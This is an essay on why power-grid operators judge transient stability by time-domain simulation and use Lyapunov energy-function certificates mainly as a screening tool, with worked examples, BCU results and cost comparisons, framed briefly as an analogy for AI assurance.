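# Why grid operators rely on simulation rather than formal stability certificates, and what this suggests for AI assurance

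## Two ways to show that a grid will survive a fault

The large generators on an electric power grid turn in step with one another. Transient stability is their ability to stay in step after a large disturbance, such as a short circuit on a transmission line. Operators need to know in advance that their grid would survive such a disturbance, and engineers can check this in two ways. They can simulate the disturbance on a computer, instant by instant, and see what the generators do. Or they can prove from the grid's equations that the generators must settle back into step, without computing the path they take. Such a proof rests on a certificate, a mathematical object that establishes a stated property of a stated model and that another engineer can check.

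Engineers have known how to construct such certificates since 1966, but grid operators and their regulators still rely on simulation and use certificates mostly to screen out the easy cases. Their reasons are relevant to AI because anyone judging whether an AI system is safe enough to use faces a related choice between formal proof and testing. How far the comparison holds depends on what each method does and does not do, and the example of a single generator shows most of this.

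### What a fault does to a generator

In a power station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor, and the generator converts that mechanical power into electrical power for the grid. The rotor keeps a constant speed while power in equals power out. The magnetic coupling between the rotor and the rest of the grid behaves somewhat like a spring. If the rotor gets a little ahead of the grid, it delivers more power and slows down, and if it falls behind, it delivers less and speeds up. Engineers measure the lead as an angle, called the rotor angle and written δ.

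A short circuit upsets the balance. The voltage around it collapses, so a nearby generator can deliver little or no power while its turbine keeps driving the rotor. According to NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, a chapter of an Indian online engineering course, circuit breakers take five or six cycles, about a tenth of a second, to disconnect the faulted section, while a steam turbine needs seconds to change its output. Mechanical power therefore stays practically constant during the fault, and the surplus speeds up the rotor.

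Once the breakers have cleared the fault, the generator can deliver power again. Because its rotor is now well ahead of the others, it sends out more power than it takes in, and the rotor begins to slow. But the rotor is still turning faster than the rest of the grid, so the angle between them keeps growing for a while. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Kundur, Paserba and colleagues, 2004), the report of an international task force on the field's vocabulary, explains that beyond a certain angle, further separation reduces the power that the generator transfers, which weakens the braking. If the angle grows far enough, the rotor speeds up again and pulls away from the others.

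This is called loss of synchronism. It can happen to a single machine, or to two groups of generators that each stay in step internally but fall out of step with each other. As the groups slip past each other, voltages at points between them swing rapidly between high and low. Protective equipment normally responds by splitting the grid, and the loss of lines and generators can cascade into a wider blackout.

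Control-room operators cannot intervene while this is happening. In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, according to the timeline in Mešter (2026), *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability*, the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of continental Europe at 12:33:19 and had separated completely five seconds later. Excessive voltage drove that collapse, and the loss of synchronism came at the end of it. A grid's ability to survive a fault has to be in place beforehand, and it depends on how much power the lines are carrying, which generators are running, and how fast the breakers act.

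### The swing equation

The motion of the rotor follows Newton's second law. Engineers call the result the swing equation:

(2H/ωs) · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

- δ is the rotor angle, which engineers measure against a reference that turns at the grid's normal speed. A constant δ means that the generator is in step. The term d²δ/dt² is the angle's acceleration.
- H is the inertia constant, the kinetic energy of the rotor at normal speed divided by the generator's rated power. An H of 5 seconds means that the spinning rotor stores as much energy as the generator delivers in five seconds at full output.
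- ωs is the normal speed in radians per second, 2π × 60 or about 377 on a 60 Hz grid.
- Pm is the mechanical power from the turbine, as a fraction of the generator's rating.
- Pe is the electrical power that the generator delivers, on the same scale. For one generator that feeds a much larger grid through a line without losses, Pe = Pmax sin δ, where Pmax is the most that the connection can carry.

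The left side is the inertia term, and the right side is the mismatch that drives the motion. Fuller versions add a damping term proportional to the rotor's relative speed, which makes swings die away.

Because the sine of δ rises until δ reaches 90 degrees and falls afterwards, the generator delivers exactly Pm at two angles. The lower one is the normal operating point, and small pushes away from it die out or stay small. The upper one is an unstable equilibrium point, where a small push sends the grid further away from it. With several generators, the equation has the same form for each machine, but each Pe also depends on the angles of all the others.

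### Simulating a list of faults

Time-domain simulation solves these equations numerically, in small steps, during the fault and after it. It is the main method that transmission operators trust for judging stability, according to *Analytical approximations of critical clearing time for parametric analysis* (Roberts, Champneys and colleagues, 2015). Operators run the simulations as part of a contingency study. A contingency is a specified fault or equipment loss that the grid must survive.

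The engineer first chooses an operating condition, which specifies how much power consumers are drawing, how much each generator is producing and which lines are in service. This choice matters as much as the fault, because a grid that survives a short circuit on a mild night may not survive the same one at peak load. The engineer then lists the faults, giving each a location, a type and a clearing time, which is the moment when the breakers remove it.

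The program then runs each case. It has three versions of the grid's equations, one for the grid before the fault, one for the grid during it, and one for the network that remains after the breakers open. It starts from a steady state, switches to the faulted equations, and then switches to the post-fault equations at the clearing time. Kundur and colleagues put the period of interest at 3 to 5 seconds after the disturbance, or 10 to 20 seconds in very large grids, where slow swings between regions can make generators lose synchronism after the first swing. About ten seconds is a reasonable middle value. A course exercise from Texas A&M University (2017) uses steps of half a cycle, so a ten-second run on a 60 Hz grid takes 1,200 steps.

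The engineer compares the resulting curves with limits to check that the rotor angles have stayed together, the voltages have recovered, and the swings are dying out fast enough. Lackovic (2015), in a training course for practising engineers, gives 6 seconds as a working limit for rotor oscillations to fall to an acceptable level. A grid can be mathematically stable and still fail this test because its oscillations die out too slowly.

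When a case fails, operators can send less power across the weak part of the network, or run a different and often more expensive power station. Planners can specify faster breakers or a new line. They can also install automatic schemes that disconnect some generators or consumers when a particular fault occurs. The engineer then runs the case again.

Much of this work has traditionally been done well ahead of time. PSERC (2005), a consortium of universities that studies power systems, described the usual practice as off-line studies that yield conservative estimates of the stability limits. So the simulation route, like the certificate route, has some caution built in. Control rooms have since begun to run studies on the live state of the grid as well, covering hundreds of contingencies every few minutes, according to Mešter.

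The core of the list comes from a rule that engineers call N-1, which requires a grid of N major components to survive the loss of any single one. Ghandhari (2021) gives the operator's version in *Stability of Power Systems*, a textbook from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The grid must at all times be able to remain secure after the unplanned loss of an important generator or transmission facility. After a loss, operators have a limited time, normally 15 to 20 minutes, to bring the grid back to a condition in which it could survive another. The loss may happen without a preceding fault or follow a short circuit, and the short circuit makes it a test of transient stability.

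The rule is a deliberate compromise. Kundur and colleagues say that designing a grid to withstand every possible disturbance would be impractical and uneconomical, so planners select the disturbances that are reasonably likely. Considering only single losses also keeps the list much shorter, because a grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses but nearly 50 million possible pairs. However, the rule treats every case on the list as equally important, whether it happens twice a year or once in a century.

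The critical clearing time measures how well a grid withstands a given fault. It is the longest the fault can last before the grid loses stability. If it is 0.3 seconds and the breakers need 0.1 seconds to clear the fault, the margin is 0.2 seconds. Engineers can find the critical clearing time by simulating the fault repeatedly, clearing it a little later in each run until the generators fail to recover. They then test times between the last success and the first failure to narrow the range.

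### Proving stability without simulating

The alternative goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov (1857–1918). *Energy Methods for Stability Analysis*, a lecture by Birchfield at Texas A&M, illustrates his idea with a ball in a valley. The ball has kinetic energy from its motion and potential energy from its height. Friction can only reduce the total. If the total is less than the ball would need to reach the lowest point of the rim, the ball will never get out, and we can know this without computing its path.

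Lyapunov's theorem replaces energy with any function that has the right properties. Let x stand for the state of the system, which for a grid means all the rotor angles and speeds. A Lyapunov function V(x) meets three conditions in some region around an equilibrium:

1. V is zero at the equilibrium.
2. V is positive everywhere else in the region.
3. V never increases as the system moves.

These conditions prove that a system which starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close. They also give a safe zone of definite size. If the states around the equilibrium with V below some value c form a bounded set inside the region, a system that starts in this set can never leave it, because V would have to rise. If V also keeps falling until the system reaches the equilibrium, every state in the set leads back there.

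A Lyapunov function covers every starting state in the set, however the system reached that state, and for all later time, whereas a simulation run follows one fault from one operating condition and stops after ten seconds. But someone has to find the function, and there is no general method for doing so.

For grids, a candidate from physics is an energy function, which adds the generators' kinetic energy, measured relative to the grid's normal speed, to a potential energy that depends on the angles between them. The normal operating point sits at the bottom of a valley of the energy surface, and unstable equilibrium points mark the passes through the surrounding hills. An energy function proves stability only if it meets the three conditions for a Lyapunov function. Birchfield notes that the main obstacle is network resistance, which adds terms whose value depends on the path the generators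 take. With those terms included, engineers can no longer claim that the energy function meets the conditions. If they leave the terms out, it does, but the proof then applies to a grid without resistance.

*Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Multi-Machine Power Networks* (Caliskan and Tabuada, 2013) traces the use of energy in stability studies to a 1947 paper by Magnusson. In 1958, Aylett worked out the exact boundary between the states from which two machines recover and those from which they lose synchronism. In 1966, Gless, and separately El-Abiad and Nagappan, explicitly introduced Lyapunov's theory.

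Methods in this family are called direct methods because they judge stability without simulating the period after the fault. They still require some simulation. The procedure in O'Reilly's *Energy Function Theory and Direct Methods*, a chapter of a standard book on the subject, begins by simulating the fault up to the moment when the breakers clear it. The engineer then evaluates the energy function at that moment and compares the result with a critical energy, the height of the relevant pass. The grid is stable if the result is below the critical energy, but a result above it is usually inconclusive, because the grid may be unstable or the test may have been too strict.

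The saving in computation is still considerable, because a fault lasts a tenth of a second and the period after it takes up nearly all of a ten-second run. Vu and Turitsyn (2014) point out in *Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* that most contingencies in a reliable grid are safe, so simulating each one in full mostly wastes computation. This is the argument for screening, in which a fast method discards the clearly safe contingencies and leaves the rest for simulation.

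### One generator, worked both ways

Suppose a generator feeds a grid too large for the generator to affect. The turbine supplies Pm = 0.8. The connection can carry at most Pmax = 2.0 before and after the fault, and nothing during it. The inertia constant is 5 seconds, the frequency is 60 Hz, and there is no damping.

Before the fault, 2.0 sin δ = 0.8, which gives δ = 23.6 degrees. The unstable equilibrium point lies at 180 − 23.6 = 156.4 degrees. If the rotor passes that angle while still moving forward, it will not come back.

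Start with the certificate. Laboratory notes from IIT Roorkee, an Indian engineering institute, show the step that makes the problem easy. Multiply both sides of the swing equation by the rotor's relative speed and integrate, and the equation becomes a statement about energy: the kinetic energy that the rotor gains equals the area between Pm and Pe on a graph of power against angle. During the fault Pe is zero, so by the time the angle reaches a value δc the rotor has gained

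0.8 × (δc − δ0)

where δ0 is the starting angle. After clearing, the most that the grid can take out of the rotor before it reaches the unstable equilibrium point δu is the area between the power curve and Pm:

2.0 × (cos δc − cos δu) − 0.8 × (δu − δc)

Under the equal-area criterion, the rotor survives if the second area is at least as large as the first. At the limit, the two areas are equal. With δ0 = 0.412 and δu = 2.730 radians, this gives cos δc = 0.0109, or δc = 89.4 degrees, and each area is 0.919.

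The same calculation in the language of energy functions uses

V = (H/ωs) × (dδ/dt)² − Pm(δ − δ0) − Pmax(cos δ − cos δ0)

The first term is kinetic energy and the other two are potential energy. Under the swing equation, V stays constant after the fault, and any damping would make it fall. The critical energy is the value of V at the unstable equilibrium point with the rotor at rest relative to the grid, which is 1.811. At 89.4 degrees on the way up, the rotor's kinetic energy is 0.919 and its potential energy is 0.892, which also sum to 1.811.

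The last step is to convert the critical angle into a time. With Pe at zero, the rotor's acceleration is constant at ωs × Pm/(2H), or about 30.2 radians per second squared. At that acceleration, the rotor takes √(2 × 1.148/30.2) = 0.276 seconds to cover the 1.148 radians from 23.6 to 89.4 degrees. This critical clearing time is about sixteen and a half cycles, well above the five or six that breakers need.

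The simulation calculates the rotor's acceleration from its current angle, updates the speed and angle over one small time step, and repeats. Steps of 0.05 seconds after the fault is cleared are coarse by professional standards but good enough here. The table gives the rotor angle for a fault that lasts 0.27 seconds and for one that lasts 0.28 seconds.

| Time after clearing | Fault lasts 0.27 s | Fault lasts 0.28 s |
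|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 87° | 91° |
| 0.1 s | 121° | 128° |
| 0.2 s | 135° | 147° |
| 0.3 s | 136° | 160° |
| 0.4 s | 123° | 175° |

After the shorter fault, the angle peaks near 137 degrees and turns back. Without damping, it would then swing forever. After the longer fault, the rotor slows almost to the speed of the grid, but its angle slowly passes 156.4 degrees and the rotor accelerates away. The two faults differ by a hundredth of a second, and trying clearing times between them, with finer steps, shows that the longest clearing time the generator survives is close to 0.276 seconds.

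NPTEL made the same comparison for a similar generator on a 50 Hz grid. The equal-area formula gives a critical clearing time of 0.253 seconds. In simulation, the generator stayed synchronized when the fault lasted 0.2530 seconds but lost synchronism when it lasted 0.2531 seconds.

The two methods give the same answer, but the algebra also shows why. The critical angle does not depend on inertia, and the critical clearing time grows with the square root of the inertia constant, H. Halving the inertia in the example lowers the limit from 0.276 to 0.195 seconds. An engineer who only simulated would need new runs to find this out, and would learn it for one generator at a time.

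### Why the certificate is exact here and not in large grids

A certificate is normally conservative, but this one gives the true limit. Mešter proves that it must for a single generator, and the proof relies on there being only one angle. The potential energy then depends only on that angle, not on how the rotor reached it, and the rotor has only one pass out of the valley on the way forward. Energy stays constant after the fault, so the states from which the rotor just fails to return all have exactly the critical energy, and the energy test puts the boundary in the right place. During the fault the rotor's energy only rises, so it crosses the critical value once, at the critical clearing time.

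Mešter also checked the theorem against a published benchmark and matched its clearing times to within 0.01 percent at three levels of loading. This match is weaker evidence than the proof, because he had adjusted the post-fault network strength at each level to fit the same benchmark.

With many generators, both of the helpful facts fail. The work done by network resistance depends on the path that all the angles take together, so no exact energy function exists for the full equations. The valley also has many passes. Using the lowest one gives a safe limit that may be far too strict. An engineer can instead try to pick the pass towards which a particular fault is driving the grid, but may pick the wrong one. In Mešter's calculation for a small test grid of three generators, which left resistance out of the energy, the energy method gave a limit of 0.081 seconds where simulation gave 0.077.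 For several faults on a larger test grid, it gave up to twice the simulated value. These errors are dangerous because they overstate the limit. A method that can do this gives only an estimate, and turning it back into a certificate makes the limits stricter.

### Five explanations for the operators' choice

Operators could have accepted that cost or paid for research to reduce it. There are at least five possible explanations for why they kept using simulation instead, and more than one may be true.

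- Conservatism: certificates reject too many cases that are in fact safe, and each needless rejection costs money.
- Modelling burden: certificates require simpler equations than real grid equipment obeys.
- Auditability: a regulator can check a list of simulated faults more easily than a proof.
- Institutional inertia: utilities built their software, rules and training around simulation, and changing them would be expensive whatever the merits.
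- Cheap computing: simulation lost its main disadvantage, as hardware reached the point where, as Vu and Turitsyn observed in 2014, it could simulate large grids accurately in less time than the events themselves take.

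## Conservatism: safe cases that a certificate rejects

Passing an energy test is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so in some cases a grid fails the test even though it would have recovered. The textbook chapter *Controlling UEP Method* (UEP stands for "unstable equilibrium point") says only that a grid that fails "may be unstable".

A false alarm is a safe case that the certificate rejects, and conservatism is the extent to which a certificate produces them. Let A be the set of all states from which the grid settles after the fault, and let C be the set of states that the certificate accepts. If the certificate is valid, C lies inside A, and the false alarms are the states in A but outside C. Engineers can measure conservatism over a list of contingencies as the share of safe ones that the certificate rejects. For a single fault, they can measure how far the estimated critical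 clearing time falls short of the true one.

Operators also stay below their limits on purpose. *Stability transfer limit calculation in a power transmission network*, a US patent, defines a grid's security limit as a level of power transmission judged safe, below the worst stability limit for all probable contingencies. People choose the size of that margin and can revise it, unlike a certificate's conservatism, which varies from fault to fault and which engineers can learn only by working out the true limit some other way.

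If C extends outside A, the test is no longer a certificate, and a low average error does not rule this out. A method that understates the limit by 20 percent for one fault and overstates it by 20 percent for another has an average error of zero, but it is still dangerous because it can accept unsafe cases of the second fault.

### Which pass sets the limit

On a grid with many generators, the method's conservatism depends largely on which pass the engineer uses to set the critical energy.

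Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Approaching the Transient Stability Boundary of a Power System*, illustrate their theory with a small grid of three generators. Setting its power flows to zero keeps the arithmetic simple and gives a potential energy of

U = 2(1 − cos δ1) + (1 − cos δ2) + (1 − cos(δ1 − δ2))

where δ1 and δ2 are the angles of the first two generators relative to the third. The valley floor is at δ1 = δ2 = 0, where U is zero. There are three kinds of pass:

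- At δ1 = 0° and δ2 = 180°, generator 2 is about to pull away alone. Here U = 4.
- At δ1 = 180° and δ2 = 0°, generator 1 is about to pull away alone. Here U = 6.
- At δ1 = δ2 = 180°, both are about to pull away from the third together. Here too U = 6.

The lowest pass on the edge of the stable region is called the closest unstable equilibrium point. Using its height, 4, as the critical energy gives a certificate that covers every direction, because a grid with a total energy below 4 cannot leave the region anywhere. Suppose a fault near generator 1 leaves the grid with an energy of 5, heading for the second pass. The grid would need an energy of 6 to leave there, so it will recover, but the test rejects it because its energy is above 4.

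This conservatism comes from ignoring where the fault occurs. Two short circuits at opposite ends of a region can disturb quite different generators, but if the same network remains after the breakers open, the closest point gives both the same critical energy. Yang and colleagues note that this energy is the highest that keeps the whole accepted set inside the stable region, and that the result is still too conservative for industrial practice. The method still has some uses in research. *An algebraic metric for parametric stability analysis of power systems* (2015) adopted it to study how stability changes with a grid's parameters, where it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on a particular fault.

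To be less cautious, engineers have to find the pass that matters for the particular fault. They had been trying since the mid-1970s, using rules of thumb such as taking the unstable equilibrium point nearest to the grid's path during the fault. *A BCU Method for Direct Analysis of Power System Transient Stability* (Chiang, Wu and Varaiya, 1994) replaced these rules with a definition. If the breakers never cleared the fault, the grid's path would eventually leave the region from which the grid could still have recovered, at a place called the exit point. Just as a ball set down exactly on a ridge would roll along it to a pass, the post-fault equations lead from the exit point to an unstable equilibrium point on the region's edge, which is the controlling unstable equilibrium point for that fault.

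Chiang and colleagues proved that the path during the fault must cross the energy level of the controlling point before it reaches the edge of the stable region. A test at that level therefore still rejects every unstable case, provided that the grid has an exact energy function. Grids with line losses do not have one. The test is also less conservative. In the example, the critical energy for the fault near generator 1 rises from 4 to 6, and the false alarm disappears.

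### The BCU method

The definition does not tell an engineer how to find the point, because nobody knows the edge of the stable region in advance. Chiang and colleagues found a way round this with a simplified set of equations that has no inertia. In the full equations, a mismatch between mechanical and electrical power changes a rotor's speed. In the reduced ones, the mismatch sets the speed directly:

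dδi/dt = Pmi − Pei

for each generator i. The reduced grid moves like a ball in syrup, which rolls downhill and stops as soon as the ground is level. If line losses are small, and under some further mathematical conditions, its passes have the same angles as those of the full grid and lie on the edge of the corresponding stable region. The reduced equations also have half as many variables. The method's name, BCU, stands for "boundary of stability region based controlling unstable equilibrium point", and it has four steps:

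1. Simulate the fault without clearing it, and follow the angles until the potential energy reaches its first peak. This is approximately where the path crosses the ridge of the reduced grid.
2. From there, follow the reduced post-fault equations, which lead along the ridge towards a pass. Stop when the total power mismatch reaches its first minimum.
3. Use the angles at that minimum as the starting guess for a numerical solver, and find the nearby angles at which every mismatch is zero.
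4. Take those angles, with all rotor speeds at zero relative to the grid, as the controlling unstable equilibrium point.

The method uses the energy at that point as the critical energy. In total, it needs two short numerical runs and one set of equations to solve, but no simulation of the full grid after the fault.

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 50 generators and 145 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and consumers connect. The method's critical clearing times were slightly shorter than the simulated ones for every fault except one, for which the method gave a longer time. In a discussion printed with the paper, Vittal and Fouad of Iowa State University reported nearly sixty further cases on four grids. When the grid was heavily loaded, the starting guess from step 2 could be far from the answer. In one case a generator's angle was 34 degrees in the guess and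 90 degrees at the controlling point. They needed a more robust solver than the paper had described, but with that solver the guess was a very good starting point. With a less robust solver, an engineer may find the wrong pass and calculate a meaningless critical energy.

### How much conservatism remains

Yang and colleagues compared BCU with simulation for six short circuits on a standard 39-bus test grid. The table gives their results for a model without line losses.

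| Location of fault | Limit by simulation | Limit by BCU | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 3 | 0.669 s | 0.519 s | 22.4% |
| Bus 9 | 0.690 s | 0.653 s | 5.4% |
| Bus 14 | 0.874 s | 0.804 s | 8.0% |
| Bus 20 | 0.478 s | 0.444 s | 7.1% |
| Bus 31 | 0.454 s | 0.435 s | 4.0% |
| Bus 39 | 0.628 s | 0.587 s | 6.4% |

The average shortfall is 8.9 percent, and it rises to 18.4 percent in a model with losses. These errors are substantial, but they cause a false alarm only when the actual clearing time falls between the estimated limit and the true one. None would do so on a grid whose breakers clear faults in a tenth of a second. The shortest BCU limit in the table is more than four times that long, and the shortest with losses, 0.147 seconds, still exceeds it. Conservatism therefore does little harm on a grid with a wide margin, but starts to matter when operators want to load the lines until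 little margin is left.

More computation can also reduce conservatism. If every state in the accepted set leads to recovery, then so does any state that flows into the set a moment later. Yang and colleagues used this to expand the set by tracing the grid's motion backwards in time. Six such steps cut the average shortfall from 8.9 to 5.6 percent and added about a tenth to BCU's running time. They also proved that a set which starts entirely inside the stable region eventually grows to fill it. Each step adds a little of the calculation that direct methods were meant to avoid, so greater accuracy takes more time.

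### The Tokyo Electric test

Six faults on a small grid don't show how many false alarms an operator would see on a real contingency list. The best evidence comes from a test on a far larger grid model, reported in *Transient Stability Evaluation of a 12,000-bus Power System Data Using TEPCO-BCU*, a 2005 conference paper by Tada, Takazawa and colleagues. TEPCO-BCU is a program that the Tokyo Electric Power Company and its partners built around the BCU method. The model had 12,000 buses and 1,300 generators. The team compared the program's result with a detailed simulation for each of 199 contingencies, some of which could disable as many as 16 pieces of equipment.

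| Verdict of TEPCO-BCU | Contingencies | Stable in simulation | Unstable in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 184 | 184 | 0 |
| Potentially unstable | 15 | 13 | 2 |

All 184 contingencies that the program classified as stable were stable, but 13 of the 15 it flagged were false alarms. It therefore rejected 13 of the 197 safe contingencies, or 6.6 percent, which is a good result for a method with a reputation for excessive caution. For operators in the control room, however, 87 percent of the warnings were false.

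The absence of missed cases is weak evidence because the list contained only two unstable contingencies. A program that missed a third of all unstable cases would still catch both 44 percent of the time. The people who ran the test had also developed the program. They came from Tokyo Electric, Cornell University, the software company Bigwood Systems and the US grid operator PJM. One of them, Chiang, had devised BCU with Wu and Varaiya.

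The program relied partly on simulation. It first applied a sequence of fast tests derived from BCU, then passed any contingency that looked unstable or undecided to a second stage that combined BCU with simulation. According to the team's timings, the first stage handled 163 contingencies and the second handled 36. Since the program called 184 stable, at least 21 of those verdicts must have come from the second stage. Energy tests alone would have left more than twice as many cases undecided.

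Some of the 13 false alarms may have occurred because the program could handle only a simplified model of the equipment that regulates each generator's voltage. The developers expected this simplification to make the results more conservative. In an earlier trial on Tokyo Electric's own grid, they left out the damping that some of this equipment provides, and the results became too conservative to be practical.

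Simulating ten seconds of one contingency in detail took about 600 seconds on the team's computer, while TEPCO-BCU took about 18 seconds per contingency on average. At those rates, simulating the whole list would take 33 hours. Screening it with TEPCO-BCU and then simulating only the 15 flagged cases would take about three and a half hours.

Even so, Tada and colleagues wrote that after decades of research on direct methods, it had become clear that simulation "cannot be completely replaced", and that the two should complement each other. *TEPCO-BCU for Transient Stability Assessment in Power System Planning Under Uncertainty*, another paper on the program, repeats this judgement and reports good results on grids of up to 50,000 buses. The developers had an interest in promoting the method, which makes their view that it could not stand alone more credible.

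### What a false alarm costs

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the operator does next. If the operator simulates each flagged case, the 13 false alarms in the Tokyo test add a little over two hours of computing on a 2005 desktop machine, and much less on current hardware.

If the operator must follow the certificate, it has to change how the grid runs until every contingency passes. Usually this means sending less power through the part of the network where instability would start. Generators on the exporting side, which are often cheaper, must produce less, and generators on the importing side must make up the difference. Engineers call this redispatch. Tada and colleagues tried it on a four-generator test grid, using a program that shifted production between generators until the grid reached a required energy margin. The program found a solution on its third attempt, at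 a higher fuel cost than the cheapest schedule without the stability requirement.

Suppose a busy corridor can safely carry 1,000 megawatts but a certificate accepts only 900. If replacement power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, losing the other 100 megawatts costs $3,000 for each hour the limit binds, or about $26 million if it binds all year.

Data from a real operator give a similar order of magnitude, although the limits there did not come from certificates. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in 15 US states and one Canadian province. For one set of lines whose capacity depends on stability, it replaced limits from simulations run in advance by engineers with limits from simulations of current conditions. Powertech Labs, which sells the simulation software, cites a conference paper by MISO's staff for the results: congestion on these lines cost $31 million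 in 2014 under the old limits, then $0.7 million in 2015 and $0.1 million in 2016 under the new ones. Weather, fuel prices and equipment outages also change from year to year, so the new limits may not account for the whole drop. A more direct comparison, of several market cases under both kinds of limit, found that the new limits saved an average of $7,187 an hour in production costs.

Overly strict limits have other drawbacks. In the presentation *MISO Real Time Dynamic Security Assessment*, MISO engineers Thappetaobula and Umlor (2020) explain that higher limits let more wind power onto the grid. With higher limits, MISO also does not have to arm some of the automatic schemes that disconnect generators after a fault. Such a scheme can trip a generator when reliability is not at risk.

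### Simulated limits are conservative too

The MISO figures support the idea that excessive caution is expensive, but they also provide the best objection to the claim that operators chose simulation because certificates are too conservative. The expensive limits came from simulation, and operators accepted them for years.

*On-going Research and Development*, a chapter in a survey of control-room tools for stability, describes how engineers at Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, worked out limits in advance that would hold over a wide range of conditions, and stored them in a database for the control room. They often studied a worst-case scenario. A full study of one main corridor took several months, and some limits were more than a year old by the time operators applied them. According to the chapter, the limits were "still conservative and could be improved" for some of the conditions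 that operators actually met. MISO's older limits likewise assumed the most restrictive situation, with high transfers on several routes at once, and applied for as long as a piece of equipment was out of service.

If operators could tolerate that much caution from simulation, the same fault seems a weak reason to reject certificates. A fast direct method might even have reduced the total caution. Before control rooms could simulate hundreds of contingencies every few minutes, an operator could in principle have run an energy test on the grid's actual condition. Even if that test understated the clearing time by 10 or 20 percent, it might have allowed more power to flow than an exact simulation of a worst case that hardly ever occurs. Tada and colleagues expected that assessing stability online could shrink operating margins by a factor of ten or more, but they gave no data for this figure.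 We can't settle the comparison from the published tests, because Yang and colleagues measured clearing times, while MISO measured transfer limits and dollars.

The objection has a good but partial answer. An offline limit is cautious because of the conditions the engineer assumed. Anyone can see what those were, and running the same program on milder conditions removes the excess caution. MISO did this in 2012 when it moved its simulations into the control room, where they now update the transient stability limits about every 15 minutes. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has calculated some of its limits this way every 10 minutes since November 2024. Feeding live data to an energy test removes the same excess but leaves the gap between the set of cases the test accepts and the true edge of the stable region. To close that gap, engineers need a better energy function, a better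 choice of pass or more computation.

The reply explains why simulation was the better long-term investment, but not why operators accepted large and visible costs from months-old limits in the decades before control rooms could run simulations online. Hydro-Québec moved slowly because it saw limited economic gain in real-time limits, which would arrive too late for transactions that traders had already planned. The accuracy of either method had little to do with it. Recalculating limits a few days ahead for particular constrained situations offered the best gains, so Hydro-Québec aimed its research at that.

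### Rejected as a judge, useful as a filter

Conservatism explains reasonably well why operators do not let certificates alone set their limits. If they did, each false alarm would restrict the grid, most often on heavily loaded routes, where restrictions cost the most. The number of false alarms may matter less than the fact that a certificate can confirm only safety, so a rejected case may still be safe. In the Tokyo test, the operator needed to act on two of 15 contingencies, but the energy test flagged all 15. Cutting the false alarms from 13 to three would still have left five warnings and no way to tell them apart without a second method. An operator that maintains a simulator for that purpose can also use it to set the limits.

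Conservatism did not lead grid operators to reject certificates altogether. *Toward Simulation-free Estimation of Critical Clearing Time* (2015) describes screening with an energy method before simulation as the usual approach. Conservatism is useful in screening, because a screening tool must never discard an unstable case but can pass some stable ones on to simulation. Mitra, Benidris and colleagues (2016) deliberately used this property in *A Lyapunov Function Based Remedial Action Screening Tool Using Real-Time Data*. Their tool, which the US Department of Energy funded, sorts contingencies into stable, potentially unstable and undetermined groups, and leaves the potentially unstable ones for simulation.

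A filter depends on its guarantee that the cases it discards are safe. TEPCO-BCU's developers say that a positive energy margin guarantees stability only "with respect to the provided data and model". Rejecting a stable case wastes money or computing time, but an unstable case that the certificate accepts because the model left something out would never reach the simulator.

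## Modelling burden: what the mathematics requires of the grid

When engineers leave equipment out of a certificate's model, it is often because nobody knows how to include it. Simulation is much more flexible, because a simulator only needs a rule for each component that calculates its next small change from the present state of the grid, and engineers can use any rule they can write as code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this flexibility as one reason why industry relies on simulation in *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems*. A certificate needs a function of the whole grid's state that never increases as that state changes, starting from any state in the region the certificate covers. Adding one component can make the function increase somewhere in that region. The engineer must then find another function and prove that it never increases, even though the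 rest of the grid is the same.

For this reason, direct methods were slow to incorporate new equipment, while a simulator would have needed only a new block of code for each addition. Chiang and colleagues trace the progress in a reply printed with their 1994 paper on BCU. In 1981 Bergen and Hill kept consumers' loads as separate points in the network, whereas earlier models had merged them into the connections between generators. Other researchers added voltage-dependent loads in 1984 and changes in a generator's internal magnetic field in 1985. In 1992 Hiskens and Hill added static var compensators (devices that support the voltage) and their operating limits.

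### Why losses break the energy function

The oldest obstacle is resistance. In a network with losses, the electrical power that generator i delivers is a sum over all the generators j to which it is connected:

Pei = Σ EiEj [Bij sin(δi − δj) + Gij cos(δi − δj)]

Here Ei and Ej are the generators' internal voltages, Bij is the strength of the lossless part of the connection, and Gij, the transfer conductance, represents the resistance. The sine term changes sign when i and j swap places, so one generator receives exactly what the other sends. This part of the connection behaves like a spring, whose stored energy depends only on how far it is stretched. The cosine term has the same sign at both ends, so both generators supply that power and neither gets it back.

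Suppose two generators with voltages of 1 both start at 0 degrees relative to a third and both end at 90 degrees. If they move together, the angle between them stays at zero, its cosine stays at 1, and the loss term adds πG, or about 3.14G, to the energy. If one completes its move before the other starts, the loss term adds only 2G. The amount is 57 percent larger on the first route even though the grid ends in the same state, so no formula based on the final angles alone can give both answers.

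This would not matter if some other function could do the same job. In *Study of the existence of energy functions for power systems with losses*, Chiang (1989) proved that no general energy function exists for grids of several machines with losses, although one does exist over a bounded set of states when the losses are small. Any general recipe for constructing an energy function must therefore include a check that one exists. In *On the existence of energy function for power systems with transmission losses*, Narasimhamurthi (1984) had already shown that engineers could not in general expect to reach such a function by gradually adjusting the lossless one.

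Chiang's negative result concerns functions that must decrease from every starting state, including those from which the grid never recovers. A function that decreases only around the normal operating point can still exist, and some newer methods look for one. But the obstacle can arise even with three machines. In one such example, Wu and colleagues used the reduced equations without inertia and found a closed loop on the edge of the stable region that the angles could circle forever. According to a theorem in Chiang and colleagues, a system with an energy function cannot have such a loop there.

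Researchers have found exact energy functions for special cases. *Development of an Energy Function Reflecting the Transfer-Conductances for Direct Stability Analysis* (1997) derives one by assuming that every line has the same ratio of resistance to reactance, but lines built to different designs have different ratios. *Synchronization and Transient Stability in Power Networks and Non-Uniform Kuramoto Oscillators* (2009) reviews the field and finds that work on lossy grids covered either special benchmark problems or "sufficiently small" transfer conductances.

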